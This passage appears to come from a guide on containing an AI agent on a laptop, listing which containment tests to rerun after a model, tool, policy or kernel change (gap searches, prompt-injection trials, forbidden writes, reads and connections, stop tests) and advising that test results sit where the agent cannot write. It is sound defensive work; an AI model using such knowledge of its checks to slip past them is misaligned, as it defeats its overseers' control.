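| A new model | The agent may try routes that the old model never considered | The search for gaps, the prompt-injection trials and the impossible task |
| A new tool | The tool may bring a credential, a destination or a background service | The tests of reads, connections and the stop |
| A policy edit | A rule may allow too much or block necessary work | Both tests for the edited protection, and every forbidden action |
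| A kernel update | Security features, system calls and TPM measurements may differ | The whole table |

A kernel update also serves as the planned host change required in the table, so the owner can test for false stops without arranging a separate change.

The fixed rules don't need retesting when the agent edits its own prompts and tools, though these edits may change how the agent behaves within those rules. If an edit could change whether the kernel blocks a write or the proxy blocks a connection, the owner should move the edited file into the core before testing again.

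Most of the tests in the table can run as a script. The script belongs in the core, and its results should go where the agent can't write. Each time the launcher starts the agent, it can run the quickest checks, such as attempting a forbidden write, read or connection, and stop if any check fails. The owner has to run the tests that involve restarting the laptop by hand.
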